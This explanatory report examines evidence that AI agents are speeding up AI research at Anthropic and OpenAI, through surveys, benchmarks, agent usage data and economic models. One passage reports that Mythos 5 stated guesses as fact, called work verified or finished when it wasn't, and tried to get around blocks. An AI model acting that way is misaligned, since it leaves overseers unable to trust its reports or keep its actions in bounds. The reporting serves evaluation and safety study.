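Anthropic acknowledges that this check had its own bias, because it looked only at claims of success. If people report the contributions that impress them most, a second look will tend to lower estimates of their value, while useful contributions that nobody reported aren't counted. The follow-up is good evidence that first impressions were too favorable, but it can't show how much research Mythos Preview contributed in total.

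### Whether Claude could replace the researchers

Anthropic says the strongest reason for its conclusion is that, in its own daily use, the models don't seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic describes this as a qualitative judgement by its Responsible Scaling Officer, based on conversations with employees and observations of their work. It admits that the basis for this judgement is hard to convey, because the model does so well on any task defined clearly enough to become a formal test.

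The company also surveyed 18 people about Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four thought it had a 50% chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic didn't discuss the answers with the respondents this time, but suspected that doing so would lower these numbers, as it had with the previous model.

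METR has criticised Anthropic's use of an earlier survey of this kind. In May 2026 METR reviewed the part of the company's February Risk Report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because too few people had taken part, the answer options were too coarse, and the questions were poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no. METR's own work had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to questions like these.

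METR also objected to the argument, saying that Anthropic had paid too little attention to the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could replace researchers entirely. METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated an important field of research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* makes clear that this conclusion doesn't extend to Mythos Preview. The review also doesn't cover the poll of 130 employees, which had a larger sample but still relied on people's own estimates.

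Records of what models do at work may be more useful than opinions about the models. Anthropic had Claude search 886 everyday uses of Mythos 5 for mistakes that a competent employee wouldn't make. In 41 of those uses, Mythos 5 stated an unchecked guess as fact. In 16, it reported work as finished or verified when it wasn't, and in nine it tried to get around a block instead of stopping.

In one case, an engineer asked Claude to watch a change to the company's live systems. Claude reported that everything looked healthy, but it had checked for only one kind of error while 77,000 errors of another kind built up. When it investigated, it underestimated the problem by a factor of 20. In another case, it called a reporting tool "verified end-to-end" without running it, and the tool failed as soon as the user tried it.

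Such mistakes are fairly rare, but they limit how much work people can delegate. Claude stated an unchecked guess as fact in about one use in 20, and an engineer who can't tell which uses are affected has to check many of the others too. The counts are minimums because Claude did the searching and looked for clear cases.

METR tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved, and the tasks were too easy to show the limit of its ability. But on a separate open-ended research task, it made poor choices about how to measure success and which information mattered most. According to the assessment Anthropic published, METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate leading-edge projects lasting several weeks, and it later concluded the same about Mythos 5.1.

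In Anthropic's test of research decisions, Mythos Preview improved on the researcher's choice 64% of the time at moments when the researcher had gone wrong. Anthropic's models did so only about 20% of the time at 127 other moments when the researcher had chosen well.

### CoBench

After the timed tasks stopped being informative, Anthropic built CoBench, a test based on its own past problems. CoBench gives a model a snapshot of the company's code, logs, internal messages and documents from an earlier date. The model has to find the root cause of a problem that Anthropic's engineers later solved. The snapshot doesn't contain the solution, and another model grades the answer against the cause the engineers found.

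This task is much closer to real work than speeding up a small program. The evidence is scattered through a large organisation's records, and some of it is irrelevant. The model also gets no running score to improve.

CoBench tests whether a model can explain a known problem. Mowshowitz reports scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased model that Anthropic calls Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and perhaps much more. Such a model would also need skills that CoBench doesn't test, such as choosing promising experiments.

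The percentages apply to an unusually hard set of problems, because Anthropic left out those that Mythos Preview could already diagnose reliably. Suppose Anthropic removed 100 of 200 problems. If Model 2 could solve those 100 and 63 of the rest, it could solve 81.5% of the original set. The selection also lowers Mythos Preview's score, which makes it more surprising that Mythos 5 scored below it.

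That result suggests CoBench is a noisy measure of a model's usefulness. Mythos 5.1 later scored slightly below Claude Opus 5, even though Anthropic's staff found it somewhat more useful for this kind of work. Mythos 5.1 may have scored lower because it ran shorter investigations with the same budget.

### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic introduced CoBench in its August 2026 Risk Report, which covered events up to mid-July. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the company's merged production code, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs of R&D Acceleration* (2026). Anthropic said AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its pace.

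Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but said it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests had saturated and it was seeing early signs of a possible acceleration.

The same report also covered Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) describes it as apparently more powerful than the company's best released models. Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic as calling it somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the improvement was smaller than that from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. Because Anthropic uses Model 2 only internally, tests of released models may understate how much AI was helping the company's researchers that summer.

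The finding that AI has not doubled the pace of progress also depends on whether the current pace is compared with the past pace or with the pace without AI. In September, Anthropic called its use of recent models a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress. This implies that progress would have been slower without AI, perhaps because the easier improvements are running out. A company can therefore depend heavily on AI without progressing much faster than before.

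Suppose a laboratory made 10 units of progress a year before it had useful AI. Now that the easy ideas are gone, it would make only 6 without AI, but it makes 11 with AI. That is 1.1 times what it made before, and 1.8 times what it would now make without AI. If AI then raised progress to 12.5 units, the laboratory would make more than twice what it would without AI, but only 1.25 times what it made before. Benzinga's account compares progress with what it would now be without AI. The threshold that Mowshowitz quotes from the report compares progress with the rate before AI began to speed it up, which is harder to double if research is becoming more difficult.

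The measurements also arrive late. Anthropic says its indicators lag behind events, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration.

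## OpenAI's measurements of its research agents

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had built an automated research intern, which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here*, chief executive Sam Altman had set two goals in October 2025: the intern by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

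OpenAI itself judged that it had met the goal, and it doesn't name a test that the system had to pass. Its headline success rates cover tasks of up to eight hours, so they don't show how often agents finish work that takes days. But its September report and a November follow-up give unusually detailed figures on how a laboratory's researchers use agents.

### Agent hours and spending

By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. Until June, their total running time had been less than the hours people worked. The figure measures running time rather than output, so if a researcher has four agents attempt the same task for two hours each, they add a full workday even if she uses only one of the results.

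The median researcher was using more than $600 of model output a day, and the top tenth more than $7,000. These figures use the prices an outside customer would pay, so OpenAI's own costs may be much lower. "Researcher" here means anyone in the research organisation, including project managers and people who build infrastructure. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about language models, notes that median spending was about $150 a day in June and rose steeply from late July. His best guess is that staff had just gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

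Spending kept rising. OpenAI's November report put the October median at $2,400 a day and the 90th percentile at $23,000. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that each researcher was running 5.7 agent workdays per calendar day, 11 times as many as in May. This figure can't be compared directly with the 3.1 from August, because calendar days include weekends. For someone who works five days a week, it comes to about 8 per day worked.

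Agents also use chips that could otherwise run experiments. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) reports that the share of research computing power spent on running coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. It doesn't give the share itself, so it could have gone from 0.01% to 1% or from 0.1% to 10%.

### What the agents work on

To find out what all this activity was for, OpenAI used a list of research tasks from Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI. Economists who study automation often use O*NET, a database of the tasks in about 1,000 American jobs, but its descriptions of computer research are too vague to show which parts AI can do. Epoch AI therefore wrote its own list of more than sixty tasks, based on published work and brainstorming, and divided it into six phases:

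1. **Decide** what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
2. **Design** research ideas and engineering plans.
3. **Build** code and datasets.
4. **Run** training, tests, hardware and services for users.
5. **Analyse** experiments, models and outside work.
6. **Communicate** findings and decisions.

Each phase has subcategories. "Run", for example, includes monitoring training runs, keeping large clusters of chips working and keeping the service to users stable. Epoch AI also rated how far current AI automates each task, from 0 (no use) to 5 (little or no human involvement). A rating of 2 means AI speeds up parts of a task that a person mostly does, and a 4 means AI does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises. Epoch AI acknowledges that these ratings are opinions. It suggested that laboratories could also use the list of tasks to sort their records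 of AI use.

OpenAI sorted the tokens its coding agents produced into categories, all of which grew between January and August. Code for research and infrastructure was the largest category in January. Technical help and monitoring runs grew notably, while high-level planning remained a very small fraction of the total.

Token counts are a poor measure of importance. A decision to cancel a project might take one sentence and save a month of work, while the code for a single experiment can run to thousands of lines. Planning would therefore account for a small share of the tokens even if agents made half the decisions. OpenAI says that people still set its priorities and judge which results to pursue, which is more direct evidence that agents don't make that many of the decisions.

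OpenAI's researchers also posted less in one of the main internal channels where they ask other teams for technical support, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel that took over the questions. Fewer people came to several teams' troubleshooting office hours, and one team stopped holding them. If agents now answer those questions, they also save time for the colleagues who used to answer them.

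### Success rates and human help

OpenAI had an AI agent classify whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. It grouped the tasks by how long they would probably take a person. From January to July, success rates generally rose in several groups, but agents still needed a lot of steering. In the last six months of data, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention.

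The rates leave out every task whose outcome the classifier found uncertain. If agents attempt 100 tasks and the classifier marks 40 as successes, 40 as failures and 20 as uncertain, the published rate would be 50%, while the true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. Open-ended research is probably harder to classify than a bug fix, so the results may mostly describe tasks with a clear outcome. OpenAI also dropped graph points based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users, which keeps a few unusual users from skewing the trend.

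According to the November report, the estimated rate at which agents completed tasks on their own rose between March and October, from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours.

The agents' success rates vary widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded on their own at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35% of those that involved launching one, and 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. For broader categories, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* lists 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

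Because of this variation, the overall success rate can rise without any improvement in the agents. Suppose researchers give agents only two kinds of task, monitoring and serving code, with the success rates above. If monitoring makes up 20% of the tasks, agents succeed at 36% overall. If it grows to 60%, they succeed at 57%. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Such a change could also lower the overall rate, since people tend to try harder tasks when they get a better model.

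Even a success rate of 46% can save a good deal of time if failures are easy to spot. Suppose a task takes three hours by hand, and it takes 20 minutes to instruct an agent and check its work. If the researcher has to redo every failure from scratch, the average time is

$$20+0.54\times180\approx117\text{ minutes},$$

a speedup of about 1.5×. At March's rate of 23%, the average was 159 minutes and the speedup only 1.1×. But if checking takes an hour and a half, because the agent's work looks finished when it isn't, the October agent saves nothing. TechRadar reports that apparently completed work can contain mistakes that take people substantial effort to correct.

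### More experiments and more chips

In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest since the company began tracking it in January 2025. The rise coincided with wider use of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but OpenAI points out that it also coincided with a large increase in computing power.

The number of experiments each person runs equals the computing power available per person divided by the computing power each experiment uses. If a laboratory doubles its chips per researcher and experiments stay the same size, it has enough computing power for twice as many experiments, with or without agents. But researchers might not have had time to write and monitor that many by hand, and the extra chips would then have sat idle without the agents. In that case, the increase could depend on both the chips and the agents, and dividing the credit between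 them would make little sense.

OpenAI's published figures cover its whole research organisation over a period when chips, agents and models all changed. To separate the agents' effect, OpenAI would need a comparison, such as one between teams with equal computing power but different access to agents. A ten-minute test and a week-long training run also each count as one experiment, so if agents lead people to run many small tests, the experiment count can rise faster than what researchers learn.

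One episode suggests that chips were already scarce. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted work with Astra to more secure research environments because of the model's hacking skills. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the number of processors assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59% in the following week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed capacity. Researchers evidently had plenty of other experiments waiting, so computing power probably limited how many they could run.

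The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that code per active contributor had also risen several-fold from its level before 2025. Like the eightfold rise at Anthropic, this figure measures the quantity of code.

### A faster draft model for GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI has also named specific contributions. In the clearest one, GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's flagship model in July 2026, improved a small helper model used for speculative decoding.

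A language model normally writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips have to read the model's parameters from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. With speculative decoding, a small draft model quickly guesses the next few tokens, and the large model checks all of them in one pass. The large model keeps the guesses up to the first one it rejects, then supplies the next token itself. One pass through the large model can therefore produce several tokens.

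The standard method doesn't change how often the large model writes each token, so a bad draft model wastes time but doesn't make the text worse. If the draft model gives a token probability $q$ and the large model gives it probability $p$, the large model accepts the guess with probability $\min(1,p/q)$. Suppose the draft model would write "cat" 50% of the time and the large model 40% of the time. The large model accepts 80% of those guesses, so "cat" appears $0.5\times0.8=40\%$ of the time, which matches the large model's own rate. After a rejection, the large model chooses among the tokens to which the draft model gave too low a probability.

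If the draft model guesses $k$ tokens and each has an independent chance $\alpha$ of acceptance, one pass produces on average

$$\frac{1-\alpha^{k+1}}{1-\alpha}$$

tokens. With four guesses and an acceptance rate of 80%, that is about 3.4 tokens. Raising the rate to 87% gives about 3.9, or 15% more. A smaller draft model that guesses equally well also helps, because the guesses themselves take time.

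According to OpenAI's *How GPT‑5.6 fuses frontier intelligence with frontier efficiency* (2026), Sol designed and ran hundreds of experiments on the draft model's size, structure and features. It then launched the training run and monitored it, stepping in when hardware failed or training became unstable. The changes raised token-generation efficiency by more than 15%. OpenAI doesn't say what the search cost or describe the earlier draft model, so it is hard to tell how strong the baseline was.

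The gain makes a finished model cheaper to run, which helps research when researchers depend on agents all day. It could also speed up training. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *ReSpec* that generating text can take more than 75% of the time in reinforcement learning. If it takes 75% and becomes 1.15 times as fast, training time falls by about 10%. But they also found that speculative decoding helps less with large batches, and that the draft model becomes outdated as training changes the large model. OpenAI doesn't report using Sol's draft model to speed up training.

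Sol also rewrote kernels that OpenAI uses in production. These rewrites and other kernel improvements together cut the cost of serving models by 20%, but OpenAI doesn't say how much of the saving came from the rewrites.

### Luna's post-training

When it launched GPT-5.6, OpenAI said that Sol had post-trained Luna, a smaller model in the same family. A researcher had given Sol a loosely specified prompt to find the right settings, choose the chips, start the training script and check that everything worked. One OpenAI researcher said that a team of senior researchers might previously have done this job.

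The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* quotes a later clarification from OpenAI employee Jason Liu that the settings came largely from Sol's own post-training. Sol had to adapt them to a smaller model and run the job, which Liu estimated would otherwise have taken two staff researchers perhaps two extra weeks. That is a substantial saving of engineering time on a model OpenAI released, but Sol did not develop a new training method.

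### The GPT-6 models

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a test built from 41 real bugs in the company's research experiments, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra scored 78.05%, compared with 68.3% for Sol and 50% for GPT-5.5. Astra solved four more problems than Sol. Astra's score was still below the level OpenAI treats as a sign of "High" capability for AI self-improvement.

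In another test, the agent has one H100 chip and tries to train a small language model faster. The score is the percentage by which it cuts training time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast. Sol scored 9.69%, or about 1.1 times as fast, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 14.5%. Astra did better than Sol, but OpenAI cautions that the test doesn't show that an agent can design and run full-scale training.

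OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind its newest models came from. For GPT-6 Astra, they credited all the main ideas to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Infobae, researchers working on post-training and safety monitoring again credited all of them to people, but some pre-training researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was his own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

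In a survey in the November report, staff said they would give up a median of 40% of their team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. In a separate question about computing power, the median was 30%. If 60 people with agents are worth as much as 100 without, agents make each person's labour worth about 1.7 times as much (1/0.6). This estimate falls within the range of 1.4× to 2× that METR's respondents gave for value, and both are based on opinion.

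*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, states that the survey included 101 people. It also cites OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index, on which leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate, for a period starting in late 2024, is 14 points a year. The difference might reflect help from agents, but more computing power or the different periods could also explain it.

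### An outside check on Codex's code

Most of OpenAI's research code is private, but the code for its agent Codex is public. Epoch AI used it to study the people who build Codex. It analyzed 7,524 pull requests (proposed changes) merged between April 2025 and June 2026, focusing on 41 core contributors.

Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each estimated how long each change would take an experienced engineer who knew the code and worked without AI. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, divided the hours evenly among the days on which the contributor saved work on that change, and added up each person's hours for each day. A daily total of 24 hours or more is more work than anyone could have done by hand in a day, even without sleep.

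| Quarter | Contributor-days | At least 12 hours of work | At least 24 hours of work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| April–June 2025 | 101 | 14.9% | 2.0% |
| July–September 2025 | 422 | 7.1% | 0.7% |
| October–December 2025 | 578 | 7.3% | 1.0% |
| January–March 2026 | 913 | 18.0% | 5.1% |
| April–June 2026 | 844 | 25.1% | 8.2% |

The first and last quarters are incomplete, and the 2.0% in the first comes from only two days. The increase since late 2025 is much larger than sampling error would explain. Still, on 75% of days in the last quarter, contributors merged less than 12 hours' worth of work. For someone who spent eight hours on this code, that would be a speedup of less than 1.5×.

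The three estimates agree well on which changes are larger but poorly on how long they take. For the median change, the highest estimate was 2.5 times the lowest. Dates can also cause errors. If an engineer works on a change for four days and saves it only on the last, all the hours are counted on that day, so 30 hours of work can seem to have been done in one day. This could happen without AI, but it would explain the trend only if people had started saving their work less often.

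Epoch AI treats the results as an upper bound on time saved, since the engineers wouldn't have done some of this work without AI. The study also covers work on a software product, not experiments on models. It supports OpenAI's claim that its engineers produce more code, but it can't confirm the success rates or the number of experiments, because only OpenAI can see that data.

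## From faster tasks to faster AI progress

Engineers at OpenAI and Anthropic now merge several times as much code as they did before they had agents. Estimating how this affects AI progress requires working out how the extra code changes a researcher's total output, and then how that change affects the pace of a laboratory that also needs chips. Another approach is to look directly for acceleration in results, such as published discoveries or benchmark scores.

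### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the research

In July 2026, Kwa calculated what Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per person implies for researcher uplift. He assumed that researchers used to spend half their time on code, roughly the median answer among people he asked, and that AI helps with nothing else. He then used a Cobb-Douglas production function, the standard formula for output that needs more than one input:

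$$Y=C^{\beta}N^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $Y$ is research output, $C$ is the amount of code, $N$ is the amount of other work, and $\beta$ is the share of time spent on code before AI. The square-root rule used earlier for Ines, the hypothetical researcher, is this formula with $\beta=0.5$.

Under this formula, a researcher who spends her time well keeps coding for half the day however fast coding becomes. An hour of coding yields more lines, but each extra line is worth proportionally less, and the two effects cancel. The amount of other work therefore stays the same, and the uplift is

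$$8^{0.5}\times1^{0.5}=\sqrt{8}\approx2.8.$$

The formula also fixes how easily code can replace other work. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. If coding becomes 1% cheaper relative to other work, a researcher who spends her time well raises the ratio of code to other work by $\sigma$%. At $\sigma=0$ the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without more of the other. At high values they are like butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case $\sigma=1$, and the general formula is

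$$Y=\left[\beta C^{\rho}+(1-\beta)N^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}.$$

Kwa didn't know which value of $\sigma$ fits AI research, so he tried a range. Every row of this table assumes eight times as much code.

| Elasticity $\sigma$ | Speedup per hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
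| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

At $\sigma=0.5$, extra code is of little use without extra thought, so researchers cut their coding from half the day to a sixth and do two-thirds more of everything else. To merge eight times as much code in that time, they must be coding 23 times as fast. At $\sigma=2$, they code for most of the day and need only a 4.8× speedup, but they do two-thirds less of their other work. Total research output is nearly the same in both cases.

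This agreement is partly luck. Near $\sigma=1$, the effect of a small change in $\sigma$ is proportional to $\frac{1}{2}(\ln M)^2-\ln M$, where $M$ is the factor by which code output rises. That expression is zero when $M=e^2$, or about 7.4, and only 0.08 when $M=8$. If code output rose 20-fold, the estimate would be about 18 times as sensitive to $\sigma$ as it is at $M=8$.

The assumed share of time spent coding matters far more. If coding took up 30% of the working day before AI, the Cobb-Douglas uplift is 1.9×, and if it took up 70%, the uplift is 4.3×. Kwa says he is substantially uncertain about the 50% he assumes.

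The eightfold figure is also based on lines of code, and AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers wrote about 1.83 times as many lines per task when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 gives 4.4 times as much code, which lowers the uplift to 2.1×. Kwa also tried a version in which AI speeds up unimportant code more than important code. The uplift in that version was 2.3–2.7× without the correction for extra lines and 1.8–2.1× with it.

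He doubts that wordiness explains much of the recent growth in Anthropic's code per person, which rose from 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025 to 5.8 times in the next quarter and 8 times in the quarter after that. AI was already writing most of the code when that rise began, and he thinks the newer models aren't much wordier.

Some of the new code may also have little value. Kwa's colleagues have used AI to redo a project's whole statistical method for a single sanity check. The formula already gives extra code less value, but people may write more of it than the formula predicts, for instance because coding with AI is fun. But AI probably helps with more than code, and a speedup of only 1.3× on everything else would raise the 2.8× figure to 3.2×. Kwa's central estimate is 2.5×, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

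### Computing power as a limit

Greenblatt's rule turns researcher uplift into a progress multiplier. It makes progress proportional to

$$L^{0.55}K^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is the amount of research labour and $K$ is computing power. With computing power fixed, an uplift of 2.8× gives $2.8^{0.55}$, or about 1.8×, and a laboratory would need 3.5× to double its pace. Anthropic's estimate in April implied an exponent of only about 0.19. With that exponent, 2.8× gives 1.2×.

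The rule is another Cobb-Douglas function, so it assumes that enough labour can always make up for a shortage of chips. If the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 1, a fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on progress, however much labour is added. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument for such a ceiling. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, but cited Oberfield and Raval's estimate of 0.7 between labour and capital in American manufacturing.

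Keeping Greenblatt's weights and changing only the elasticity gives these multipliers:

| Researcher uplift | Progress at $\sigma=1$ | Progress at $\sigma=0.7$ |
|---|---:|---:|
| 2.8× | 1.8× | 1.7× |
| 100× | 12.6× | 4.5× |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 6.4× |

At today's levels of uplift, the choice hardly matters. It matters a great deal for forecasts about laboratories that have automated their research completely.

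There is good reason to doubt that an elasticity of 0.7 applies to AI research in the long run. It would also mean that, with a fixed staff, no number of extra chips could speed up progress by more than about 4×. That would mean today's researchers could work at a quarter of their current pace with almost no computing power, which is hard to believe. A limit could still hold for a year or two, before researchers had time to find methods that use fewer chips.

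*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* compares three imaginary companies that each get 10 million H100-years of computing. SlowCorp has a week to use it, NormalCorp has a year, and AutomatedCorp has 50 years. AutomatedCorp also has 50 times as many staff as NormalCorp, all of them world-class, and represents a lab whose AI researchers think 50 times as fast as people. NormalCorp should need at most about a tenth of its year to make as much progress as SlowCorp, because a week is too short to learn from one experiment before planning the next. By analogy, full automation should speed up progress at least tenfold, and the paper's best guess is 20×. These estimates are guesses based on hypothetical companies, but accepting them means rejecting the ceiling of 6.4×.

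In 2025, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between computing power and labour from data on four AI laboratories between 2014 and 2024. The data can't yet settle whether these are substitutes or complements, because the result depended on the measure of computing power. Computing power and labour came out as substitutes when Whitfill and Wu used total computing power, and as complements when they allowed for the growing size of leading models, which increases the computing power each realistic experiment needs.

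Direct evidence is mixed too. OpenAI's researchers had other experiments ready to run on the chips that restrictions on Astra freed up, which suggests that a shortage of chips was limiting their research. Two leading contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun told METR that they spent only $3,000–4,000 each on computing for all their records, and one said the bottleneck was ideas. But a speedrun experiment takes minutes, unlike a full-size test of a new pre-training method.

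Laboratories also keep buying chips. Kwa estimates that computing power triples each year, which under Greenblatt's rule is enough by itself to multiply the speed of progress by about 1.6 each year. If computing power grew eightfold over two years while researcher uplift reached 3.5×, progress would be 5.1 times as fast. Anthropic's threshold excludes the effect of added computing power, so only a doubling would count toward it.

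### Discoveries in public

If AI is speeding up research, published results should eventually show it. In August 2026, METR looked for a change around January 2026 in the rates of discovery in software security, mathematics and optimisation. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain.

The change in software security was dramatic:

| Software | Vulnerabilities in all of 2025 | In 2026, up to | Share of 2026 total credited to AI |
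|---|---:|---:|---:|
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 42% |
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 46% |
| Firefox | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 1.3% |

The number of discoveries overstates their importance. The number of serious vulnerabilities generally rose more slowly than the number of minor ones. In the first half of 2026, the number of vulnerabilities reported rose by 45% over the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose by 10%. This gap may narrow, because attacks can come long after a discovery.

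Mathematics probably sped up as well. New papers in combinatorics rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, although more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. In 2026, AI also helped settle three problems from well-known lists of open questions, including the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when polynomial functions can be reversed. METR calls this weak evidence of an acceleration.

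METR found no clear acceleration in optimisation. Besides the speedruns for NanoGPT and CIFAR-10 image classifiers, it tracked a text-compression contest, the chess program Stockfish, two measures of progress on a kind of scheduling and planning problem, and the theoretical limit on how fast a computer can multiply large matrices. METR offers four possible explanations for why its results for optimisation differ from those for software security.

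People may have spent more on finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million in model credits for finding and fixing them, about 400 times METR's estimate of the cost of all the human labour on the NanoGPT speedrun.

Optimisation may also be harder for language models. A model searching a large program for vulnerabilities can succeed by finding any one of them, but a model entering a speedrun has to beat the existing record.

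Secrecy is the third possibility, and METR finds it plausible for AI research. A laboratory that discovers a cheaper way to train models gains by keeping it from competitors. Anthropic also limited what outsiders can do by making the public version of Claude Fable 5 less effective at work on leading language models. But secrecy is a poor explanation for the whole pattern, because AI companies have little reason to hide a better chess program, and anyone can enter the NanoGPT speedrun with a public model.

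The last explanation is poor data, which affects several of the seven series. Nobody has set a record in the compression contest since October 2023. One of the planning series gets a single new figure a year, and its latest is from 2025. The upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent has fallen by only 0.0024 since 2010. None of these series could have shown an acceleration that began in January 2026. Stockfish is more informative because testers measure every development version. It has gained about 50 points of playing strength a year since 2013, and the only change credited to a language model made it 0.6% faster. The evidence that optimisation has not accelerated therefore comes mainly from Stockfish and the two speedruns.

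### Low apples and high apples

Agents may also find the easy optimisations quickly and then stall. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an agent to a robot that picks apples faster than a person but can't reach the upper branches. If the robot can reach a share $\lambda$ of the apples, the share left on the tree is

$$\lambda e^{-r_Hx_H-r_Ax_A}+(1-\lambda)e^{-r_Hx_H}.$$

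Here $x_H$ and $x_A$ are the amounts spent on people and agents, and $r_H$ and $r_A$ are the rates at which they find apples. The first term covers the low apples, which people and agents can both pick, and the second covers the high apples, which only people can pick.

Suppose the agent can reach 30% of the apples and finds them ten times as fast per dollar as a person does. Taking $r_A=1$ and $r_H=0.1$ per $1,000, each would pick the following share of the tree when working alone:

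| Money spent | Agent | Person |
|---|---:|---:|
| $1,000 | 19.0% | 9.5% |
| $2,000 | 25.9% | 18.1% |
| $3,000 | 28.5% | 25.9% |
| $4,000 | 29.5% | 33.0% |

The first $1,000 spent on the agent produces as much progress as $2,100 spent on a person, but the second $1,000 adds only 7 points. So agents' contributions don't add up the way human work does. An agent may produce a week's worth of human progress in one run, but a second run won't produce another week's worth. Cunningham and Shetty give two estimates of how much an agent could achieve on well-studied problems in March 2026: about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another.

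In this example, METR's expenditure horizon, where the two columns would be equal, is about $3,400. A laboratory should stop paying for the agent at about $1,350, because after that the next dollar buys more from a person. By then the agent has picked 22% of the apples, which would have cost about $2,500 in human labour, so it has saved the laboratory less than $1,200. METR suggests this saving as an alternative measure. It reflects an agent's economic value better than the horizon does, but it is harder to estimate.

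The speedrun partly fits the model. METR found that each further 1% improvement took about the same amount of human labour as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, and the model predicts this kind of steady return for people. Older agents levelled off early, but GPT-5.2, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 kept gaining something from each doubling of their budget, well into the thousands of dollars, so their limit is less sharp than a robot's reach.

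The horizon also depends on how many of the easy improvements have already been found. An agent that starts where another agent stopped will find fewer and appear weaker. Once agents' returns diminish no faster than people's, the lines for agents and people may never cross, and the horizon loses its meaning. If that happened throughout AI research, many definitions would count the field as fully automated.

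Most economic models of AI research predict that better AI makes progress permanently faster. In the apple-picking model, each new generation of agents instead gives a one-time jump, after which people continue making progress at their old proportional rate. If new generations arrived frequently, the jumps would look like steady acceleration. The process could sustain itself without people only if each generation improved the next by more than the previous generation had improved it. Whether that happens depends on how many fairly easy improvements nobody has found yet.

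The model omits three important factors: human discoveries that bring new improvements within an agent's reach, the cost of experiments, and the help that AI gives to people. Muon was one such discovery, and later entrants, including agents, tuned and combined its variants. The last omission is serious because Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up their research mainly by assisting them.

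### The trend in capabilities

Faster progress can also be looked for in the capabilities of the models themselves. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, and Anthropic keeps its own version. Anthropic fits a straight line to the scores of its best models over time and checks whether the scores of newer models rise more steeply. The line for models up to Claude Opus 4.6 rose by about 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview scored about 5.8 points above that line, roughly five months ahead of the trend.

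*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Anthropic as saying that the gains it could identify were "confidently attributable to human research, not AI assistance". The company had interviewed the people involved, who had worked with an earlier, less capable generation of models. It called this its most direct evidence but also the hardest to support in public, because the details would help competitors. A larger training run may also have contributed to the jump.

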